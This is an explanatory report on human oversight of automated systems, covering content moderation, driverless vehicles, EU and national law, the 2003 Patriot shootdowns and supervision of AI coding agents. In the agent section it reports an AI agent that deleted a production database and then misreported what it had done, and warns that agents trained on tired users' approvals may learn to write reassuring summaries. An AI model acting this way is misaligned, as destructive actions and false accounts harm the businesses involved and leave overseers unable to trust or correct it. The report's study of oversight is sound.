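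The Financial Times quoted a Meta insider who said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Critics inside the company also complained of inadequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some in platform safety teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

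The Guardian published further accounts on 25 November 2026. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays employees' complaints that the systems misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrongful removal reversed. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed.

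Employees called what remained "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré reports that some kept only half or two-thirds of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says some lost that share. Either would be a large cut to the teams that are supposed to catch a model's mistakes while the company is still introducing it.

The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that the new models are to blame, because the group may have become better known and some of the takedowns may have been correct. Meta denied any political bias in its enforcement and repeated its 13% and 10% figures.

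The employees and the company could both be right, because an average improvement of 13% might combine a large gain in English with a loss in languages where Meta has few people left to notice it. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, welcomed the potential of the new systems but asked for regular audits and independent oversight. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". Publishing error rates for each language should add little work, since Meta would need them to decide where to put its remaining reviewers.

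## Who is responsible, and what the law requires of supervisors

The Slovak association that disputed hateful posts could see the platforms' mistakes but had no power to correct them. Some supervisors inside companies are in the same position. They have the job title, a screen and perhaps a stop button, but lack the ability to substantially reduce harm that Baum and Laux require of a human overseer. After an accident, a company can blame such a nominal supervisor as easily as an effective one.

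### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and what would reduce it.
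- Self-control: the supervisor can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive, lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Suppose the employee who watches the driverless bus sees a coat caught in the door but needs a shift manager's permission to stop the bus. In the earlier example, the bus stopped with a second and a half to spare, so if asking for permission takes five seconds, the bus will stop too late.

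The employee therefore lacks causal power in this emergency. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". A stop that needs permission is a pseudo-option when the harm is seconds away, but it is a real option when there is time to get permission, as when a slowly leaking tyre will become dangerous by the evening.

The employee has epistemic access, because they can see the coat and know that the bus should stop. The manager has the power to stop the bus but hasn't seen the picture. Together they have the knowledge and power they need, but they can't combine them in time.

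Under the permission rule, the employee lacks the power to stop the bus themselves but still has self-control. They are awake, and they decide to call the manager and do so.

The employee also has fitting intentions, at least at first. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may avoid overriding it if they expect to have no good explanation. Having to ask for permission could have the same effect, since an employee whose manager has refused several requests may stop asking.

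The obvious remedy is to let the employee stop the bus first and explain afterwards. A needless stop delays the passengers only briefly, so the company loses little by trusting the employee's judgment.

On common philosophical accounts, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues conclude that a supervisor is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, an employee who called the manager at once is not to blame for the moving bus, though they would have been to blame for not calling. The managers who wrote the rule had the power to change it and could have foreseen the delay.

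This account doesn't specify how much power or knowledge a supervisor needs. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because the answer depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing university admissions software may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what a supervisor lacks than for certifying that a supervisor has enough power and knowledge.

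People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment with a simulated supervisory task (*Don't blame me*, 2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment shows how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. But a company that gives its supervisors no real choice should not expect them to feel answerable for the result.

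### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame a supervisor who had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the supervisor protects the reputation of the technology and its builders, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After the reactor shut down automatically, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency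 pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble, and a blockage in that pipe set off the accident. The designers had also given the operators a misleading control room.

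A fair objection is that the operators did make the accident worse, which Elish accepts. If everyone who works near a complex machine can blame its design, nobody has to do the job carefully. Prosecutors in Tempe charged the Uber car's supervisor and not the company, but she did have a steering wheel and a brake to intervene with.

The four conditions help divide the blame in such cases. The Tempe supervisor had causal power, and would have had the relevant knowledge if she had kept watching the road. Her self-control is harder to judge, because Uber had made it more difficult for her to stay attentive. Some blame was therefore reasonable. But Uber's managers also had power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues allow several parties to be responsible for the same risk, so holding the company responsible doesn't require excusing the supervisor.

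Blame might also be useful if it makes supervisors more careful. Sterz and colleagues think that feeling accountable could make people more attentive, but could also cause stress or make them reluctant to override a system. Blame can help only with things the supervisor can influence, which for an operator at Three Mile Island did not include the missing water gauge.

### Green's case against oversight rules

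A legislature can create moral crumple zones by requiring human oversight without checking that people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, and some emphasise human discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human input, but none of these define what counts as meaningful.

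Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They often override good advice and accept bad advice. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, but doesn't eliminate it.

His second argument is that ineffective oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

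Oversight also lets institutions take credit for an algorithm and pass the blame to its users. After facial recognition software contributed to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for giving them such a poor tool.

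These examples mostly involve people in the loop, such as a judge who reads a score before passing sentence. Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his evidence is less informative about people who monitor a fleet or audit removed posts. But the argument about legitimacy also applies to them. A platform can defend a poor model by pointing to its appeals process, even if few people appeal and the reviewers never see the evidence.

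Sterz and colleagues reply that people have sometimes caught errors made by automated systems, and that researchers are finding ways to help them do it. In one design, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set contains only one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues therefore want to find out when oversight works before anyone rejects it as a safeguard.

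Green wants institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, but he also would not simply remove the humans. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, then test whether people can oversee it, starting with members of the public in a laboratory and continuing with the professionals who would do the job. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments must get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm.

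Under this proposal, software could make most of the decisions where it is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, perhaps with a person supervising. Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Where the task needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however well people oversaw them, because a more accurate tool could still violate people's rights.

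Requiring evidence first is the right approach when a mistake is serious and hard to undo, but people may go on suffering from a worse human process while an agency runs its tests. A company could limit that harm by starting with a small deployment and expanding it only as the evidence improves. Laboratory tests are weak evidence about rare failures late in a shift, so even a well-tested arrangement needs monitoring afterwards.

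### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring effective supervisors than most of the policies Green surveyed. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

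- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two abilities provide causal power, while understanding the system and its output provides epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, although its penalties encourage companies to comply. They also criticise the list for mixing a specific device, the stop button, with vague aims such as understanding a system's limitations. The list covers the system's output but not its input, which a supervisor may need to understand just as much.

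Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use a system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank's supervisor had to ask permission before stopping a fast-acting credit system, the bank would probably struggle to show that the supervisor had the necessary authority.

Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 as requiring someone on the loop. That person must be able to monitor the system, so just being reachable would not normally be enough. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which puts them in the loop. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

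None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay.

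Article 14 will also have little direct effect on driverless cars or content moderation. Cars come under separate EU approval rules, and ordinary moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Regulators can fine a provider or deployer that breaches its duties under the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms. The Act does not make the individual supervisor pay. Injured people have to rely on other laws for compensation, such as the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

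Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual reading is that a person must be in the loop. But, as Baum and Laux note, mechanical approval can satisfy this wording, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

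Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A bank relying on either of these two exceptions therefore needs an employee whom applicants can reach and who can reconsider a refused loan, but it doesn't need anyone to monitor the software as it makes decisions.

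Companies can't avoid Article 22 merely by splitting a decision between two firms. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The organisation that controls the data is liable for breaches. It may have to pay compensation, and regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

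The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post automatically. If the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This most naturally means that a person must take part in each decision, although a platform might argue that "supervision" requires less than that. Small platforms are exempt from this requirement. The platform is liable for violations and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

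### Rules for driverless vehicles

Germany has the most detailed definition of a vehicle supervisor. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside it. The supervisor is in the loop when a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The car must then stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it.

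The technical supervisor is reachable and can stop the car, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The car must alert them early enough for them to act, and reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the connection fails. It must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million per accident. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim compensation without proving that a particular employee made a mistake. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can be liable for negligence. These rules remove much of the reason to blame the supervisor in a civil case, but they do not prevent a criminal prosecution.

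The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 more explicitly protects the "user-in-charge" on board an authorised car. While the car drives itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. They don't have to monitor its driving, but the car must be able to alert them. If it signals them to take over and they don't do so in time, they lose the immunity. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

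For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must take general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. This role is close to on-the-loop oversight by the company, but the Act does not require one person to watch each car. Regulators can fine the operator or withdraw its licence. Under an earlier law, the insurer normally compensates victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

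California's rules deal more directly with the failures described earlier. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April, though some provisions take effect later. The rules set licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. They also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which Waymo did not do during the San Francisco blackout.

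Local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless vehicles. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the officials' message. This gives people outside the company some of an on-the-loop supervisor's power to intervene. The school district in Austin lacked that power when it asked Waymo to stop. Because a stuck car can't follow an instruction to leave, emergency crews must also have access to a manual override.

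California's rules require remote staff to be qualified and reachable, but the California DMV's summary does not mention any duty to watch each car live. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the department can restrict the company's fleet size, routes or speeds. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for traffic violations, while ordinary injury law still determines who compensates a victim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a separate bill that would add further duties concerning remote staff and civil penalties for violations.

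The United States has no federal equivalent. After the investigation into remote staff, Senator Markey's office promised a bill that would set standards for their location, latency and qualifications, and require companies to report on them. Markey does not appear to have introduced it by early December 2026. His earlier AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in January, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stops and certain injuries, but would not regulate remote staff. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

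| Law | Where it puts people | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | On the loop; in the loop for remote biometric identification | Provider and deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In the loop; reachable under some exceptions | Organisation that controls the data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | In the loop for complaints, but not for removals | Platform |
| Germany's autonomous driving law | In the loop for manoeuvres that need approval; otherwise reachable, with power to stop the car | Keeper and its insurer; supervisor if negligent |
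| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Reachable if there is a user-in-charge; otherwise the operator must detect and respond to problems | Insurer pays victims first; authorised company and operator answer to regulators |
| California's 2026 rules | Reachable | Manufacturer, for traffic violations |

### Why compliance is hard to test

It is harder for an inspector to measure whether oversight is effective than to time how long a company takes to answer the phone. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments as ways to test compliance. A checklist might confirm that the supervisor has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist costs little, but a supervisor could meet every item and still miss most errors.

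Experimenters would plant errors for supervisors to find while monitoring the system for a set period, then count how many the supervisors noticed and corrected. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that a supervisor catches more than 90% of errors. Catching all of 29 planted errors would be enough, because a supervisor who catches exactly 90% would do that only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). But a supervisor who catches 95% would pass only 23% of the time. Regulators could allow some misses, but would then need many more planted errors to be equally confident.

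Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. With 20 supervisors and monthly updates, even the 29-error test would require 580 planted errors a month. The results may not apply to another workplace, because supervising vehicles can require hours of vigilance, while supervising hiring software may require training in ethical reasoning.

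Some failures have no agreed definition, so an inspector cannot count them. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions, and a system can't always satisfy all of them at once. A supervisor who overrides a hiring recommendation may make the outcome fairer under one definition and less fair under another. It is also unclear how to measure whether someone "remains aware" of automation bias, since a person can describe the bias accurately and still rely too much on the software.

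European standards bodies are working on more concrete criteria. Langer and colleagues warn that until those exist, companies could respond to an accident by claiming that almost any arrangement was the best one possible. Small firms may instead avoid useful software if they can't tell what would satisfy a court.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. Checklists could also cover supervisors' authority better than they usually do. Besides confirming that a stop button exists, an inspector could check whether supervisors need permission to press it, how long past stops took, and whether managers punished anyone for stopping the system without good cause.

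## Whether the arrangement suits fast systems

A supervisor can have full authority, a working stop button and no fear of punishment, and still press the button too late. Yet companies and armed forces often put people on the loop precisely because a system acts too fast for anyone to approve each act. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Waiting for approval would do more harm than the errors that approval would catch.
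2. Errors show themselves in time.
3. A person can then stop or undo them.
4. The system can hold a safe state in the meantime.
5. A supervisor with authority is free to respond.

If the first premise is true, the system shouldn't wait for approval. If the other four are also true, a supervisor can correct errors that would otherwise remain. Letting the system act first under supervision then seems better than either requiring approval or leaving it unsupervised.

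### Objections to the premises

Waiting for human approval may do more harm than good on average and still be right for particular acts. A robotaxi that needed permission for every turn of the wheel would be useless, but one that has stopped behind a school bus loses very little by waiting. A company that judges all its system's acts together will conclude that approval isn't worth the delay, and may drop it even where it was worth having. The company could instead judge each kind of act separately. It could then still argue that waiting does more harm than good for some kinds of act, but not that its whole system is too fast for approval.

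The people monitoring a system never see some of its errors. In the moderation example, moderators never saw 29,400 of the 30,000 wrongful removals, and a bus whose sensors miss a coat raises no alarm. Independent sensors, planted failures and random audits can reveal some of these errors, but an audit finds an error only after it has happened, which is too late if a single error can kill someone.

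A safe state may not exist, or may be safe only for the system. A parked robotaxi can block an ambulance, and a missile battery that holds its fire may be seconds from being hit. Designers can sometimes find a milder fallback than a full stop, as when a platform hides a post instead of deleting it. Where they can't, the system has to handle the emergency without help, and the supervisor can only review what happened later.

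Supervisors who are free on an ordinary day may all be busy in an emergency, as Waymo's remote assistants were during the San Francisco blackout. A company can respond by running only as many systems as its staff could handle in a surge. This is a good solution, but it loses much of the saving that made supervision attractive.

### The speed objection

The most serious objection is to the third premise. A system that acts too fast for people to approve each act may also act too fast for them to intervene. If harm follows within seconds, the supervisor has no time to prevent it and serves only to take the blame.

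This objection is right about some systems and wrong about others, because approval and intervention have different deadlines. Suppose that

- r is the time a person needs to respond, from noticing to taking effect;
- w is how long the act can wait before the waiting itself does serious harm;
- v is the intervention window.

Approval is too slow if r is greater than w. Intervention is fast enough if r is less than v. So acting first under supervision has an advantage over approval, and a chance of working, when

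w < r < v

This condition does not depend on how fast the system acts. A spam filter decides in milliseconds, but the recipient of a wrongly filtered message can usually wait hours for it, so a person has time to correct the error. An emergency brake must also act in a fraction of a second, but a needless hard stop can cause a rear-end collision a second or two later, before a person can intervene.

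Still, w and v tend to be short in the same situations. A car in heavy traffic and a missile battery under attack have little time, whether the danger comes from acting or from waiting. The objection therefore holds for many of the systems that people most want a human to supervise.

The objection that people react too slowly is weaker when the harm comes from a long series of acts, such as Knight Capital's trades. A person too slow to stop each act as it happens may still end the series before most of them occur.

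Five kinds of fast decision differ widely in how quickly a mistake does harm and in whether anyone can undo it.

| Decision | How soon a mistake does harm | Can anyone undo it? | What people can usefully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam removal | Usually hours or days | Yes, by restoring the message | Review complaints and samples |
| Account ban | Hours to weeks | The ban, but not lost income | Decide before the ban becomes permanent |
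| Robotaxi manoeuvre from a standstill | Seconds to minutes | A wrong turn, but not a collision | Answer questions while the car waits |
| Robotaxi manoeuvre in moving traffic | Seconds | Not a collision | Restrict where and when the car drives |
| Emergency braking | About a second | No | Set the sensitivity in advance |
| Trading | At once, then growing by the minute | Rarely | Set automatic limits, and shut the system down |

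A decision's place in the table can change. An account ban does almost no harm if a moderator lifts it within the hour, but it can ruin a business if the appeal takes a month. A platform that cuts the staff who hear appeals therefore makes its bans less reversible. Filtering out a job offer that expires at noon is closer to trading than to ordinary spam filtering. Robotaxi manoeuvres need separate rows for stopped cars and cars at speed, because only a stopped car can wait for an answer.

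### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Missile defence is a common example of a job that cannot wait for approval. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is much more likely.

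The Army had an early warning of the problem. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers made Patriot's firing decisions at the start of the 1991 air war against Iraq, and they reacted to targets that did not exist. Units then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Hawley still thinks the Army came out of that war trusting the automatic mode far too much.

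During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent a signal requesting identification and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the Tornado's crew did not know about.

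The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

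By this account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so they were in the loop. Requiring a person's approval did not save the Tornado, because the crew had little information beyond the computer's mistaken label.

Commanders then tried to add a human check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer meant only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

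US Central Command described the same event differently. In its summary, as relayed in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people trusted a false report. In Central Command's account, they also took agreement between similar systems as confirmation.

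Patriot's operators could abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considers the board's recommendation hindsight. The officer had a few seconds to abort the missile, but nothing on the display gave a clear reason to do so.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, compares those nine successes with the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

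These results are compatible because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. To keep friendly aircraft below 1% of its targets, it could have shot down no more than one per 450,000 sorties. A system that rarely makes a particular mistake can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires, for the same reason that most alarms about rare events are false.

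The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The general who requested Hawley's investigation complained of an "absolute trust in automation" and asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had atrophied.

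After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Hawley writes that there is often too little time for this against a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. The first premise is therefore true of ballistic missiles, but the second was badly wrong, because nothing the operators could see indicated that either target was a mistake.

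Lack of time was only part of the problem. A crew can question a label within a minute if it has another source of information and has practised using it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which will help only if they have information the software lacks. The Army began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to query it, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

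### AI agents that do computer work

An AI agent that writes software can run commands faster than its user can read them. Little of this work is urgent, so the case against requiring approval for each command rests more on the time it takes than on any danger from delay. Vorwerck (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, observes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

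Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default at the time, it asked its user to approve each action. New users switched to automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

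Anthropic interprets this as people going from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong, which is a move from being in the loop to being on it. The interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show how well people supervise. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and probably few users watched those in full.

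Requiring human approval was not working well either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

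The human testers would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so using both together would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Neither fact is likely to explain so large a gap. The comparison leaves out how many harmless commands each would have blocked. It also tested people who approve commands rather than people who watch and interrupt, though someone watching has even less time for each command.

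In the earlier cost comparison, approval would cost $0.53 per act instead of $0.20 if the approver caught 13.6% of errors rather than 80%. Supervision would cost $0.44 per act if the supervisor also caught only 13.6%. Even a poor supervisor can therefore cost less than an equally poor approver, because the approver also slows everything down.

Most of what agents do is easy to reverse. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and, for privacy reasons, nobody could check the data by hand. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four that nobody can undo.

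One of those four may matter more than the other 496. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an AI agent that wiped a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, and then misreported what it had done. A business can't recover from such a deletion unless it has a backup that the agent couldn't reach. The false report is just as worrying, because a supervisor may rely on the agent's own account to learn that anything is wrong.

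Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's point about fading skills also applies to people who hand their work to agents. The harm may spread to later models. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

The paper argues against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. It also argues against expecting well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, since that relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and training on human preferences depends on judgments from the same tired people. It accepts that better tools would help, but argues that no tool can cure fatigue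 or supply missing expertise.

Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Anthropic's figures support its claim about fatigue within a session. The claim that supervisors lose skill over months of using agents rests mostly on early studies and on what users say about themselves.

Claude Code's users refused only 3% of requests to run a command, but they rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, which is more encouraging. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste. Still, people seem to exercise judgment when the question is about something they understand and care about, such as what the agent is going to build. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and the user then review all its changes together.

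### When intervention makes things worse

The five premises omit the assumption that things go better when the supervisor intervenes. That assumption is false if the system is the better judge and the supervisor often mistakes good acts for bad ones.

Suppose a system makes one error in every 200 acts. Its supervisor recognises 70% of the errors but also objects to 2% of the correct acts. In 10,000 acts:

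- The system makes 50 errors, and the supervisor stops 35 of them.
- The system gets 9,950 acts right, and the supervisor stops 199 of those.

Only 15% of the interventions are justified. Supervision still helps if a needless intervention does less than about 18% (35 ÷ 199) of the harm that a justified one prevents. Holding a bus for a few seconds easily meets this condition, but replacing the system's decision with the supervisor's own may not.

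Now suppose engineers cut the system's error rate tenfold, to one in 2,000 acts, while the supervisor stays the same. For the supervisor to do more good than harm, a needless intervention must now do less than 1.8% as much harm as a justified one prevents. A supervisor who does nothing differently can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the system improves. The company would have to train the supervisor to intervene less often or make each intervention gentler.

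Human intervention has sometimes made things worse, as with the remote assistant's answer in Austin and the attempted repair at Knight Capital. Hawley describes a risk of being "too closely on-the-loop" in missile defence, where operators who distrust the system hold it back during an attack by many missiles at once and cannot keep up. A missile could then get through. The Army also faces the opposite danger with the same equipment, since trust in it led to the deaths of three airmen in 2003.

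A system that performs better than people on average can still judge worse than a supervisor in the cases where the supervisor objects, especially if the supervisor has information it lacks. An employee who sees a coat in the bus door is right about that departure even if the software judges departures better in general. Better average performance, such as the 13% reduction in mistakes Meta reported for moderation, therefore does not by itself justify taking away the supervisor's power to intervene.

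Whether human intervention helps depends on who is right when the supervisors and the system disagree, which a company can measure by checking a sample of interventions afterwards. If its supervisors are usually wrong, it can stop them from overriding single decisions and still let them halt the whole system. The power to halt remains useful because a total failure is easier to recognise than one bad decision, and because a good average record provides little protection against a fault that appears after a software update.

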